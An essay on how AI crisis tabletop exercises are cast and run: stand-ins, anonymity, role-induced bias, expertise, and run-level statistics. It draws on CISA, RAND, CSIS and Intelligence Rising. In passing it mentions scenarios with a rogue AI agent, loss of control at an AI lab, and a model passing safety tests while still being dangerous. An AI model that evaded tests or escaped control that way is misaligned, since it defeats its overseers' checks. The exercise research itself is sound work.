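CISA had chosen a subject on which the companies could cooperate without revealing much. It didn't disclose the incident at the time, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told Axios that the exercise helped the agency learn whom to contact at each company, and the companies learn whom to contact in government. A second exercise, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, tested a draft of the resulting playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA says about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises.

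The exercise needed people who handle incidents, and most of the players probably had jobs that involved this. CISA's director gave the opening remarks, and the experts worked through the exercise. CISA's announcement quotes the heads of security at OpenAI and Scale AI and the chief executives of several smaller companies, though a quotation doesn't prove that someone played. For Palo Alto Networks, a security company, it quotes a vice president for public policy, while Axios interviewed the company's director of threat research, who had taken part. A head of security can tell the FBI about an attack in progress but probably can't decide alone to withdraw her company's main product, so a similar group would be less useful for a scenario that depended on that decision.

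### What stand-ins know and lack

Former officials are the usual replacement for a principal. They know how a committee argues and how little time it has, and they no longer represent a department that their remarks could embarrass. But someone who left government in 2023 has never had to deal with today's AI agents while in office. They may not know which tools the agencies have bought since, or what the current president would refuse to consider. Some former officials also advise companies or hope to return to office, so they may be less free to speak than they seem.

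Serving deputies and mid-level officials know which office currently has authority and whom to call, and they would do much of the work in the first hours of a crisis. But they lack the authority to make concessions. A Treasury deputy may repeat her department's position because that is safer in front of other agencies, even when the secretary could have quickly traded it away. An exercise full of deputies may therefore look more deadlocked than a real meeting of principals.

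Analysts are the easiest participants to recruit, and some know more about AI than anyone else in the exercise. They tend to know policy options from reading and writing about them, often in the same literature the scenario came from, and most have never had to defend one to a president. They are well suited to testing a new scenario before an organiser asks a deputy secretary to spend two hours on it.

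RAND may have done something like this, intentionally or not. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action as they learned from earlier runs. If they numbered the runs in order, the only group made up entirely of officials played last and got the most polished version. That order makes sense if the aim is to use officials' time well, but it makes the groups harder to compare, because any difference between the officials and the analysts could come partly from the revisions.

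The members of Congress in the CSIS game were stand-ins too, since they played people who work for the president. They know what Congress will fund and what voters will accept, but directing an agency during an attack isn't their job. Staff from their committees also took part, according to Defense One, although the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) calls the game "Member-level". The public record doesn't separate the members' choices from those of their staff.

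### What anonymity gains and costs

Under the Chatham House Rule, people may use what they heard at a meeting but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation, used the rule for a roundtable on AGI that about 80 people attended in the US Capitol in September 2025. FAS's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) names two serving House members, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, among the participants, presumably with their consent. The roundtable was a discussion and not a role-play, but organisers of exercises offer senior guests much the same confidentiality in return for attending.

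The rule should make people more candid. An official can admit that her agency has no plan, or that she doesn't understand the briefing, without being named in the press. Organisers clearly believe this, and serving officials probably wouldn't discuss their government's weaknesses otherwise. But no AI exercise seems to have compared what similar people say with and without anonymity. Players may still hold back somewhat, because the colleagues and rivals whose opinions matter most to them are often in the room.

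Anonymity also makes the evidence harder to check. FAS writes that participants "broadly agreed" that advanced AI could pose significant risks, and attributes three definitions of AGI to unnamed speakers. Readers can't tell how many of the 80 people disagreed about the risks, or whether any of the definitions came from a member of Congress, a company employee or a campaigner. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, funded and co-hosted the event. This doesn't make the summary wrong, but sceptical readers have no list of participants they could contact to check it. The report's opening pages describe a different event, a June 2025 roundtable on AI and biology, probably because someone reused text from an earlier report. Readers can spot that mistake from the rest of the report, but they would find it almost impossible to spot a mistake about what an anonymous official said.

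CSIS released the names of some players but kept the discussion private. It announced in *Opening Remarks* (2026) that the game would be closed-door and that only the opening statements would be webcast. CSIS staff wrote the detailed account of the moves, and in the same article they conclude that Congress should fund more games with AI agents and work with think tanks like CSIS. They may well be right, but nobody outside the room can check whether the game supported that conclusion as strongly as they suggest.

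Players' public remarks afterwards are a poor substitute for a record of the game. Defense One quotes McCaul as saying China is three to five months behind the United States in AI. In the committee's statement, dated three days after the game, he says China is "no longer months behind us". The game may have changed his mind, or the second remark may just be press-release language, and notes from the session might have shown which.

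Organisers can publish more and still keep their promises to players. CISA eventually released the scenario of its first exercise, so other groups can now run it with different people. RAND writes that "many" or "multiple" participants held a view, but it could give the number without identifying anyone. Players could also approve individual quotations for release with a description such as "former deputy secretary". The host usually takes the notes and decides which parts of the discussion mattered, so a notetaker from another organisation could help by checking the summary without disclosing any names.

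## Playing one's own job, someone else's or a superior's

Suppose a mid-level US Treasury official joins an exercise. The organisers can cast her in her own job, which is called own-role play, a term that also covers jobs a player used to hold. They can cast her as a superior, the Treasury secretary, or as a counterpart or rival, such as an official at China's finance ministry or someone from a department that the Treasury often argues with. They can also give her a role she knows little about, such as head of research at an AI company. She has the same knowledge and opinions in each case, but each role draws on different parts of them and can change how she interprets the facts.

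### How an assigned role changes judgement

In one of the *Two Experiments on Bias and Conflict in Organizational Estimation* (Cyert, March and Starbuck, 1961), cost analysts and market analysts made different forecasts from identical data. The hypothesis was that people make estimates as if an error in one direction would be worse for them than an error in the other. Someone estimating costs may assume that too low a figure will get her into trouble, and someone estimating sales may fear too high a figure, though nobody has told them so. The second experiment made the payoffs explicit and compared biased ones with unbiased ones. A player in an AI exercise could make the same kind of assumption. If she plays a health secretary, she may raise the alarm early because she assumes that missing an outbreak would end a real secretary's career, even if her briefing doesn't mention careers.

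A lawsuit allows a cleaner test, because both sides can read the same file. For *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues gave pairs of people 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case, in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, sets out the procedure:

1. Each person guessed what a real judge had awarded after reading the same material. A guess within $5,000 of the right answer earned a $1 bonus. Each also named a settlement that a neutral third party would find fair.
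2. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes they submitted bids, and if the bids didn't overlap, each side paid $5,000 of the game's money in legal fees.
3. If they never agreed, the judge's actual award of $30,560 applied.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a series of experiments in which pairs of participants read the same case file, guessed the size of the award and tried to settle. Some pairs learned who was the plaintiff and who was the defendant before they read the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. The pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. Plaintiffs guessed an award almost twice as large as defendants did. Both sides knew they had the same file and were paid for accurate guesses, so the gap is hard to explain by anything except the role.

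The size of the effect is less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Players who knew their role early again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and the Bayesian analysis found that there was more likely no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, and they attribute the drop in settlements to players giving more weight to the legal arguments on their own side.

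*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann 2020) reports a large effect in a setting closer to an exercise. In Spamann's classes, 391 law students argued a Supreme Court case about insider trading in groups of three, with one student for the government, one for the defendant and one as the justice. Most had received their role and a short reading no more than 40 minutes before. More than half of those who argued for the government then predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who argued for the defendant. The justices fell in between. Before the students answered, Spamann reminded some of them that they were no longer advocates and should judge as neutral observers, but this made no detectable difference.

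This matters for the debrief, when facilitators ask players to drop their roles and say what they really think. Spamann's students made their predictions after the argument was over. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) also describes an experiment in which people's own verdicts on the evidence leaned towards the role they had been playing. A player who has spent the afternoon as the head of an AI company may therefore still overrate the company's case in the debrief. This bias could also partly explain why safety-minded players in Intelligence Rising deployed dangerous systems.

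The legal experiments may overstate the effect for some exercises, because the two sides in a lawsuit have opposite interests, while members of a cabinet committee want many of the same things. But Intelligence Rising keeps people in role for hours, which could strengthen the effect. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test in an AI exercise, though it would be easy to do. In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, for example, organisers could ask players how likely it is that China launched the cyberattack, once before handing out roles and again in the debrief.

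Babcock and colleagues reduced the bias in the motorcycle case by asking some of their 98 business students to write down the weaknesses of their own position before bargaining. The average gap between the two sides' guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,676. Only 1 of 23 pairs failed to settle, against 9 of 26 pairs who hadn't made the list. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had failed because they expected it in their opponent but not in themselves. Instead of warning players, a facilitator should probably give them five minutes to write down what is weakest in their department's position. But she should skip this step if she wants to see how a real negotiation might break down.

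### Own-role play

People who play a job they have held, as some principals did in RAND's Robot Insurgency runs, know which lawyer has to approve an order, how long that takes and whom to call when it takes too long. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to list it. An official asked to describe how her agency would disconnect a power station's control system may leave out that the night duty officer can't authorise it, but she will remember when the scenario puts the attack at 3 a.m.

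Players without inside knowledge of an institution can't tell whether a gap in its plans is real. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise at a Washington symposium where attendees played the CIA, the State Department and China during a suspected loss of control at an AI laboratory. One attendee, Peter Huang, said afterwards that no plan or manual existed for any of these events. He may well be right, since RAND's players said similar things, but an outsider playing the CIA has no way to check. A CIA officer would know which existing plan comes closest and where it would fail, though she might not be allowed to say.

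Own-role play can fail because the player knows her agency's real plans and weaknesses, and everyone will take what she says in role as a hint about them. She may answer vaguely or invent a plan. A diplomat may repeat official policy on China because colleagues are listening, even when the scenario has made that policy useless. If a player's agency is blamed in the scenario, she may spend her few minutes of speaking time defending it.

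Experience can also make people too optimistic about their own side. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes*, Babcock, Farber and colleagues (1995) gave trial attorneys and students a hypothetical case about a faulty product. Only the people in roles they had long experience of were overoptimistic about the result. This is hard to reconcile with the motorcycle experiments, in which business students with no such experience were also biased, but experience at least didn't protect the attorneys from overoptimism. An official who says in an exercise that her agency could shut down the infected robots within a day may be describing what it can do or what she wishes it could do. The facilitator can learn more by asking which office would give the order and under what authority.

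### Playing a superior

Many stand-ins are officials playing people above their own rank, as in RAND's fourth Robot Insurgency run and Shamir and colleagues' European sessions.

The Treasury official would be fairly well informed when playing the secretary. She has written briefing notes for the real one and seen which of them he ignored, and she knows what the department can deliver in a week. But she doesn't know what he says in private calls with the president, what favours he owes other cabinet members, or how much he worries about the next election, so she would have to guess at much of how he reaches a decision.

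An official who plays her own minister also gains an authority she lacks at work, and she may use it to take the decision she has been recommending for years. The notes will then record the staff's preference as the minister's choice. A committee of such players may follow expert advice more closely than real ministers would, and have better meetings, unless the players stay as cautious as they are at work. No experiment on AI exercises seems to have compared officials with the ministers they play, so it is hard to say whether players more often follow the advice or stay cautious.

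A facilitator can draw out some of what is missing by asking the player when her real superior last rejected the department's advice, and why. This can be awkward in front of other agencies, since a frank imitation of one's boss may get back to him. It is easier in a group of former officials, or if the organisers let players represent the office without imitating the person who holds it.

Playing a superior is good training for people who advise one. An official who has spent ten minutes playing the secretary, with two pages of briefing and five colleagues who disagree, may write briefing notes differently afterwards. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much whether she decides as the real secretary would.

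### Playing a counterpart or rival

A trade negotiator who has faced Chinese officials for years knows which of their demands are serious, but she has never heard what they say to each other beforehand. If the legal experiments are a guide, playing a Chinese official will make China's case look stronger to her. This is the main attraction of swapping roles, because it may correct a view that her job has made one-sided. But the participants in those experiments were law and business students with no stake in the cases they argued, and nobody knows how far an afternoon in another role would change the views of someone who has spent ten years in her own.

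The most common failure in playing someone else's job is caricature. In a half-day simulation at Georgia Tech, faculty members played governments and companies such as OpenAI. In the scenario, the World Health Organization reported that AI-enabled pathogens were spreading across Central Asia. The player for China quickly closed the borders and brought back pandemic-era lockdowns, which caused confusion and economic instability around the world. Parv Mahajan, who directed the simulation, said he could never have predicted this response and that it showed a lot about how unprepared countries might react. That may be so, but lockdowns are also the first thing a foreigner who remembers 2020 would associate with China and a virus. China's real leaders abandoned them in 2022 after they became costly and unpopular, and might hesitate to repeat them. A player who knew the arguments inside the Chinese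 government could have said whether the move was plausible.

According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, players in Intelligence Rising portrayed a much more reassuring China, at least as diligent about AI safety as the United States and usually more predictable. The players representing the Chinese government and the Chinese technology company behaved almost as one team, spending most turns at the same table planning actions together. The facilitators had presented them as separate teams and hadn't told them to do this. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than the Chinese company did.

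These mostly American and European players were more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones, and the facilitators saw no clear sign that the more confident portrayals were more accurate. So the cautious China in these games is mainly a Western idea of China, and repeating the game 43 times doesn't test that idea if each new group already holds it. The facilitators write that, over the years, they became more accepting of China winning an AI race, especially under an agreement that protects the autonomy of Western states. Part of their reasoning doesn't depend on the games, because they think losing a race is far better than a global catastrophe. But their observation that a Chinese win often came with lower safety risks depends on how Western players imagined China would behave.

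Rivals in one's own country can be just as hard to play. Intelligence Rising holds a US election every second turn, decided by dice with some allowance for events. If the other party wins, the same players have to play a different president within minutes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even US citizens did this poorly. They also report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted international agreements on AI, and that the extent depended on how players portrayed the new president. They take the wide variation in these portrayals as a sign of how uncertain a real Republican presidency would be, but some of it may come from players who didn't know how to play a Republican. Organisers who want to learn about changes of government could give the role of the new president to a new player who has worked for that party.

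### Roles that players know little about

In early versions of Intelligence Rising, Avin and colleagues tried several ways to help players who knew little about running a technology company or an AI laboratory. For some sessions, they met each player for 15 to 30 minutes beforehand to develop the role, and for others they asked players to do their own background reading. For an eight-player version, in which Alphabet and Tencent each had a chief executive and a head of AI, they wrote information sheets on the organisations and characters.

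Such help makes the game playable, but it limits what anyone can learn from it about companies. A player who learned everything about Alphabet from the facilitator will tend to act as the facilitator thinks Alphabet would, and the same facilitator then rules on whether the action succeeds. If the company's behaviour seems plausible, that is partly because one person supplied both the behaviour and the standard for judging it. Players can avoid some of this problem by reading background material from other sources.

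An inexperienced player also has few moves to choose from. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that government teams struggled to devise inventive or effective regulation and usually reacted to problems that had already appeared. They see this as a reason for governments to bring in outside experts early. That may be good advice, but a student who has never drafted a regulation would struggle in the same way even if real governments did not. In the four games that AI companies arranged for their staff, players probably had the opposite problem, since they understood the companies but had to invent policy for the presidents.

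Players who don't know a role well can still be useful. Someone who hasn't heard that companies supposedly never share safety results with competitors may propose that they do, and an expert at the table then has to explain what would stop them. In a teaching game, an unfamiliar role may even be the best choice.

### RAND's instruction and strict role-play on one decision

In RAND's "light roleplay", players may recommend something against their position's interests and ignore how any real office-holder behaves. Strict role-play removes one or both freedoms. Avin and colleagues, for example, told players to work deliberately for their role's goals within real-world constraints, so they had to pursue those goals even when they disagreed with them.

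The first turn of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario shows the difference. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. Smith and colleagues report that players saw two possible responses, which they considered mutually exclusive. If China was responsible, the United States would need to respond assertively to stop Beijing from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, the United States would need China's help to lock down networks. Suppose the committee must decide whether to recommend mobilising forces now, and the Treasury official is playing the secretary of war.

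Following RAND's instruction, she begins with the responsibilities of her position. She asks whether military communications still work and whether China could exploit the confusion. She says her department would want to mobilise, but she recommends against it because mobilising would make it very hard to ask Beijing for help later. She proposes strengthening the defences of military networks and isolating suspect data centres, which makes sense whoever carried out the attack. The notetaker records that the committee needed a faster way to identify the attacker.

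Under strict role-play, the organisers tell her to do what the current secretary would do. She believes he distrusts Beijing and likes to look decisive, so she argues for mobilisation. When the player for the State Department objects, she insists on putting the disagreement to the president. The notetaker records a divided committee. She personally thinks the decision is a mistake, but she has followed her instructions well.

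The first version better suits RAND's purpose of finding missing capabilities and plans. It lets players think about the problem, and an official can take part without impersonating someone she may have to work with. But it can make government look more reasonable than it is. If everyone feels free to set aside departmental interests, the committee may agree on a plan that real departments would argue over for a week.

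Having the player imitate the secretary strictly is better for finding out how such a meeting might go, but only if she understands him. The Treasury official may know him mainly from television, in which case she would be playing a caricature. An organiser could instead ask her to stay loyal to the department's interests without imitating its head. This keeps the conflict between departments and removes most of the guesswork about personality. The organiser could also give the role particular beliefs in advance, though that has its own problems.

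RAND's instruction also leaves it unclear whom a player is speaking for. When a Treasury official playing the secretary of war recommends waiting, readers can't tell whether she is expressing the department's interest or her own opinion. She may not know herself. Spamann's students kept leaning towards their side even after he had reminded them to be neutral. RAND could ask players to state the department's position first and their own second, and record both.

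### When to swap roles

Playing one's own job is the natural choice for exercises that prepare institutions for a crisis. If the same people will handle the real one, they can practise the phone calls they would make and discover which ones nobody answers. This depends on players being able to admit the gaps they find.

Swapping roles is better suited to teaching and exploration. A regulator who has to run an AI company for an afternoon will feel how much a company can lose by waiting for one more safety test. Swapping can also make people more candid. A researcher from an AI company who plays her own employer can't easily show how it might hide a bad test result. If she plays the regulator, she can ask the company's team the question that would expose it. That lets her use what she knows without revealing anything about her employer, though a colleague in the room may still wonder why she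 thought of that question.

It is harder to decide who should play a role when the exercise is meant to forecast. Someone who knows the job has an advantage but may also protect it or overrate its importance, and students playing people they had never met have sometimes forecast conflicts surprisingly well.

A longer exercise could include both own-role play and swapping, with players making the first decision in their own jobs, then swapping roles and making it again. There is rarely time for both when busy officials have only two hours. If the organisers mainly want a list of missing plans, they should probably keep the officials in their own jobs and ask them about their rivals in the debrief.

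## Whether expertise changes how people play

Students who act out a real conflict forecast its outcome much better than experts who only think about it. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested this on six conflicts, including a nurses' strike, a sit-in by Dutch artists and a steel company's argument about buying new plants. Some people read a description of a conflict and chose the most likely decision from a list. Game theorists, who analyse strategic behaviour mathematically, did the same. Other people, mostly university students, played the roles and argued until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Green counted that decision as their forecast.

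Across the six conflicts, the role-players were right 64% of the time on average, compared with 37% for the game theorists, 28% for people using their own judgement and an expected 27% for picking at random. These results overlap heavily with those Armstrong published in 2001, because 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts came from sessions he had reported. The other 39 came from groups Green added, who played two new conflicts.

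Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, then added three conflicts and dropped one, in which a regulator wanted a drug company to withdraw a product, because the company's opponents weren't represented. The figures below are percentages of correct forecasts for the remaining eight conflicts.

| Conflict | Random choice | Novices, no role-play | Game theorists | Students in role |
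|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' sit-in | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel plant investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
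| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Experience didn't help the game theorists. Those with less than five years' experience were right 38% of the time, and the others 29%. Game theorists beat the role-players only on the drug case that Green dropped, by 84% to 76%. When Green asked 77 academics, students, conflict managers and others to guess the accuracy of each method, they expected game theorists to do better than novices playing roles, with median guesses of 50% and 40%.

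Experts on conflicts, as opposed to game theory, did no better. Green and Armstrong, in *Value of Expertise For Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 by novices and found both only slightly better than guessing. Experts improved when someone drew out their knowledge methodically. According to *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, experts who listed similar past cases, rated the similarity and matched the outcomes were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts who only gave an opinion. This method is less useful for AI because there are few, if any, past cases of a government facing a rogue AI agent.

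Trying to see a conflict from each side may not help experts forecast it much better than chance. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested the common advice to stand in the other person's shoes. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year organisational behaviour students to think through how each party in nine conflicts would see its situation. The naval students' forecasts were right 31% of the time and the other students' 33%, where chance was 28%. When groups acted out the parties instead, accuracy was 60%.

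This is a problem for exercises in which nobody plays the opponent. In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, for example, the committee members have to imagine themselves in China's position, as the naval officers did, and years in government may not make their guesses about what China would do much better than a student's.

### The experts hardly ever played

These studies don't show whether experts would make better players than students, because the experts mostly did not take part in the role-play. Green did try two small variations in casting.

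In the nurses' dispute, two of the 22 groups consisted of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Most other groups finished within an hour, but these two were still negotiating after an hour and a half. When Green stopped them and asked how they thought the negotiation would have ended, both chose the real settlement. Of the other 20 groups, 16 got it right. Experience may have made the negotiation slower and harder without changing the outcome, though two groups are too few to establish much.

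In the steel case, Green asked the "natural leaders" in one session to come forward and made them chairmen. He gave self-declared quantitative experts the roles of finance director or chief planner. Five of the eight groups cast this way made the right forecast, compared with five of the nine groups cast at random. The difference is seven percentage points, but with so few groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40 points worse to 54 points better, so careful casting could substantially help or harm accuracy.

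Armstrong had slightly more evidence when he advised organisers not to spend much on finding close matches for the real decision makers. He cites a 1977 review of political role-playing by Mandel, who concluded that experts and novices gave similar results. He also cites a 1980 comparison by Ashton and Krammer, who found that students and non-students made decisions in much the same way. His advice is a reasonable reading of such thin evidence, but the 62% in Green's table isn't proof that casting doesn't matter, because it comes from a comparison of role-playing with other forecasting methods.

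Experts can produce a good forecast by playing. In New Zealand, the electricity company Contact Energy had executives play managers at rival generators before a new market opened. They behaved so differently in the game from how they believed the market would work that they ignored the result. A manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future", and ignoring it had come at some cost to the company. Students would probably have had fewer beliefs about electricity trading to protect, but they might also have made worse bids.

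### Were the conflicts, the hindsight or the coding to blame?

Armstrong's worry about cases that happen to surprise experts applies to Green's conflicts too. Other researchers suggested that some conflicts suit game theory better than others, so Green chose his three new ones to resemble conflicts that game theorists had tried to predict. The game theorists got 39% right on those, compared with 26% on the earlier five, but role-players still got 63%. Green also split the eight conflicts by how hard the game theorists had found them. Role-players made 49% fewer errors than the game theorists on the easier half and 45% fewer on the harder half. If the choice of surprising cases explained role-play's advantage, that advantage should have been much smaller on the easier half.

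Hindsight is harder to rule out. Green disguised the names and excluded anyone who correctly identified a conflict, so players rarely knew the real decision. But whoever wrote the list of possible decisions usually did know, and may have unintentionally made the real one sound more natural. For two conflicts, football pay and nurses' pay, the researchers wrote the list before the outcome was known. Role-players averaged 71% on those two, while the other two methods each averaged about 40%. This is reassuring, but it is only two cases.

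Judging which forecasts were correct also took some interpretation, because real settlements are messy and Green had to decide which option on the list came closest. He asked five raters to score every option from 0 to 10 for how useful it would have been as a forecast. They agreed only modestly, and for three of the eight conflicts most of them thought no option fully matched what had happened. Still, the role-players' forecasts averaged 6.6 and the game theorists' 4.3, compared with an expected 4.1 for random choices.

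Critics might also object that Green's game theorists were poor ones. Only 21 of the 558 he wrote to sent forecasts. They were unpaid, and there is no sign that they built formal models. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, thinks the biases in the design favoured game theory, so role-playing's real advantage is probably larger. Green also stands by his original conclusion in his reply to commentators, *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002). They are probably right that role-playing forecasts better than game theory, but this doesn't settle who should play the roles.

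The bigger difficulty for AI exercises is coming up with the options. Green's players chose among three to six decisions supplied to them, whereas players in most AI exercises have to think of their own. A student who has never run a union can choose sensibly between "strike" and "no strike", but she is much less likely to think of giving a government institute early access to a model, or of asking cloud providers to cut off a customer. So expertise could add many options even if it doesn't help players choose among known ones.

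### Elites, students and the public in the same experiment

Political scientists use a more direct method, running the same experiment on both elites and ordinary people. Joshua Kertzer's 2022 meta-analysis covered studies of this kind that assigned treatments at random. The elites were political ones, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers, and the comparison group was a sample of the public or another group that was easy to recruit. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) re-examined his results in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*. Of 162 comparisons between elites and others, only 19, or 11.7%, showed a statistically significant difference after a correction for testing so many at once.

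Each comparison behind this figure tests whether a treatment moved the two groups by different amounts, so it can miss differences in what the groups would choose. Suppose that learning of a rival's progress raises support for deploying an AI system from 30% to 40% among officials, and from 60% to 70% among students. Both groups moved by ten points, so Kertzer's method would find no difference, even though most of the officials would wait and most of the students would deploy. In this case, an organiser could use students to learn how players respond to a change in the scenario, but would get the wrong answer about whether the company deploys.

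Guntermann and Lenz also point out that elites and the public will look alike in any experiment whose treatment affects neither group. They warn that we may not be able to say with confidence that the two groups respond alike until researchers have run more experiments with real effects, or have at least checked that participants noticed the treatment. In a separate analysis, they found a strong correlation between the decisions and attitudes of elites and those of the public, which supports Kertzer.

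Kertzer also found that elites and the public held similar views on foreign policy once he controlled for demographic differences. Anton Peez, a political scientist in Frankfurt, gives education, age and income as examples of these differences. On this account, a retired ambassador's views differ from a student's partly because she is older and richer. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), a blog post about the paper, concludes that elites' expertise is less valuable because they argue from class and demographic biases.

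That conclusion matters less when an organiser wants to know what a committee of officials would decide, because the officials' age and education would influence the real decision too. It is more useful for choosing stand-ins. A 58-year-old hospital director with a graduate degree may resemble a deputy secretary more than a 23-year-old public policy student does, and she is far easier to invite than the deputy secretary. No one seems to have tried choosing stand-ins this way in an AI exercise.

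An older comparison by Alex Mintz, Steven Redd and Arnold Vedlitz (2006) points the other way. They gave a counterterrorism problem to American students and military officers, and the two groups gathered information differently and made different choices. The researchers cautioned against generalising from students to people who make security decisions. The conflict with Kertzer is less direct than it appears, because they compared what the groups did, whereas he mostly compared how far a treatment moved them. Officers also differ from students in age, training and who chooses a military career, so the result doesn't show that experience caused the gap.

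Reid Pauly's 2018 study, *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, is closer to an AI exercise because its evidence comes from games. Pauly examined records of American crisis games from the Cold War and found that the players, who were officials and military officers, were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. In more recent surveys, large shares of the American public have approved of nuclear strikes in hypothetical wars. The difference may not be due to seniority, because the players also lived in a different decade and argued with colleagues for hours, while the survey respondents answered alone. Students who spent two days in the same game might have become reluctant too.

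Seniority may also affect how people play through their incentives more than their knowledge. Curtis Bram ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found all of them similarly willing to entrench their own party's power when they could. The tendency was strongest among committed ideologues, people who saw their opponents as especially threatening and politicians in very competitive districts. A briefing sheet can tell a stand-in that their seat is hard to hold, but the stand-in may not feel that pressure.

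Experienced people seem to be reliably wrong about one subject, public opinion. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024, and found that the elites consistently thought the public more isolationist than it was. Players in AI exercises regularly have to guess how the public would react to a cyberattack or a wave of layoffs, and usually nobody plays the public. If the players are all former officials, they could share the same mistaken guess. Adding a recent poll to the briefing pack would probably help more than adding another expert.

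### Engineers and policy people in AI exercises

"Expert" can mean several things at an AI exercise. An engineer from an AI company has technical knowledge, such as how a model might pass a safety test and still be dangerous. A civil servant has policy experience and knows which department can order a data centre to shut down. A minister has rank, so she is used to deciding with little information and knows she will take the blame. Green's game theorists had technical knowledge of their own field, and his union negotiators had something like policy experience. The officers in Mintz's experiment had both experience and some rank. None of these studies varies one kind of expertise while holding the others fixed.

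According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that players from technical AI backgrounds often concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business tended to talk about governance structures or how the market would develop. The facilitators also saw players' knowledge of AI risk increase over the years. Better-informed groups spent more of the game on the harder parts of race dynamics and coordination.

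Both observations are plausible. Players who already know what a safety test is can go straight to discussing who would check the results if China and the United States agreed to share them. Avin and colleagues had similarly remarked that earlier games were more useful for everyone when players arrived knowing more about AI and the settings in which people make decisions about it. A facilitator can explain the basics in ten minutes, but that leaves less time to play.

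But the observations don't isolate the effect of expertise, because players' backgrounds varied mostly between games, and those games also differed in date, client and facilitator. For instance, Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw more creative play in person than online. If engineers happened to play in person more often, the creativity that came from meeting in person would be wrongly attributed to their background.

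Time is an even bigger confounder. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of the period. In games played before then, the early turns tended to be about data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms. Players in 2024 knew more about AI than players in 2020 had, but they had also lived through two years of headlines about it, and the facilitators had run dozens more games. Any of these could have pushed a group towards harder problems.

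Roles may also account for part of the difference. In Intelligence Rising, company teams have more reason to talk about research, and government teams to propose regulation. If engineers tended to be on company teams, they would have talked about research regardless of their background. The facilitators' paper doesn't break down the observation by role. The facilitators also knew the players' backgrounds when they formed these impressions, and people who expect engineers to talk about breakthroughs are more likely to remember when they do.

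We also can't infer much about players' decisions from what they pay attention to. Policy people may spend an hour on governance and then deploy the system anyway. No team, whether made up of specialists or students, delayed the most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns, but the rules often gave teams no reason to wait. If the rules push everyone to the same choice, the results can't show whether expertise affects it.

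The way people play can depend on both who they are and the scenario they are given. A scenario can be so forceful that anyone would respond in the same way, or so vague that the result depends almost entirely on who is playing. To separate the two effects, organisers need to run the same scenario with different kinds of players, and more than one scenario with the same kinds of players. If officials play only the cyberattack and engineers play only the AI-generated virus, organisers cannot tell afterwards whether a difference in the results came from the players or the scenario.

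### Why twelve players are not twelve observations

Players in a run influence each other. If one confident person says early on that China must be behind the attack, eight people may think so by the first break. Armstrong describes a study in which Brief and colleagues asked 44 people to imagine that they sat on the drug company's board and had to send in their vote because they couldn't attend the meeting. Of these, 39% voted to take the drug off the market, but when people played the board together, none of the boards did.

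The unit of analysis is therefore the run, not the player. Green counted forecasts this way, so the 170 students who played the steel company in groups of ten gave him 17 forecasts. Readers who see "most of our 120 participants" in a report on an AI exercise may imagine 120 separate opinions.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of players in each run and ρ (rho) measures how alike players in the same run are. If they are no more alike than players from different runs, ρ is 0. If everyone in a run gives the same answer, but runs differ, it is 1. The formula comes from adding up variances. Suppose each player's answer has variance σ². The sum of m answers contains m of these variances, plus m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average, which is σ²/m multiplied by the design effect.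 Dividing the total number of players by the design effect then gives the number of independent people who would supply as much information.

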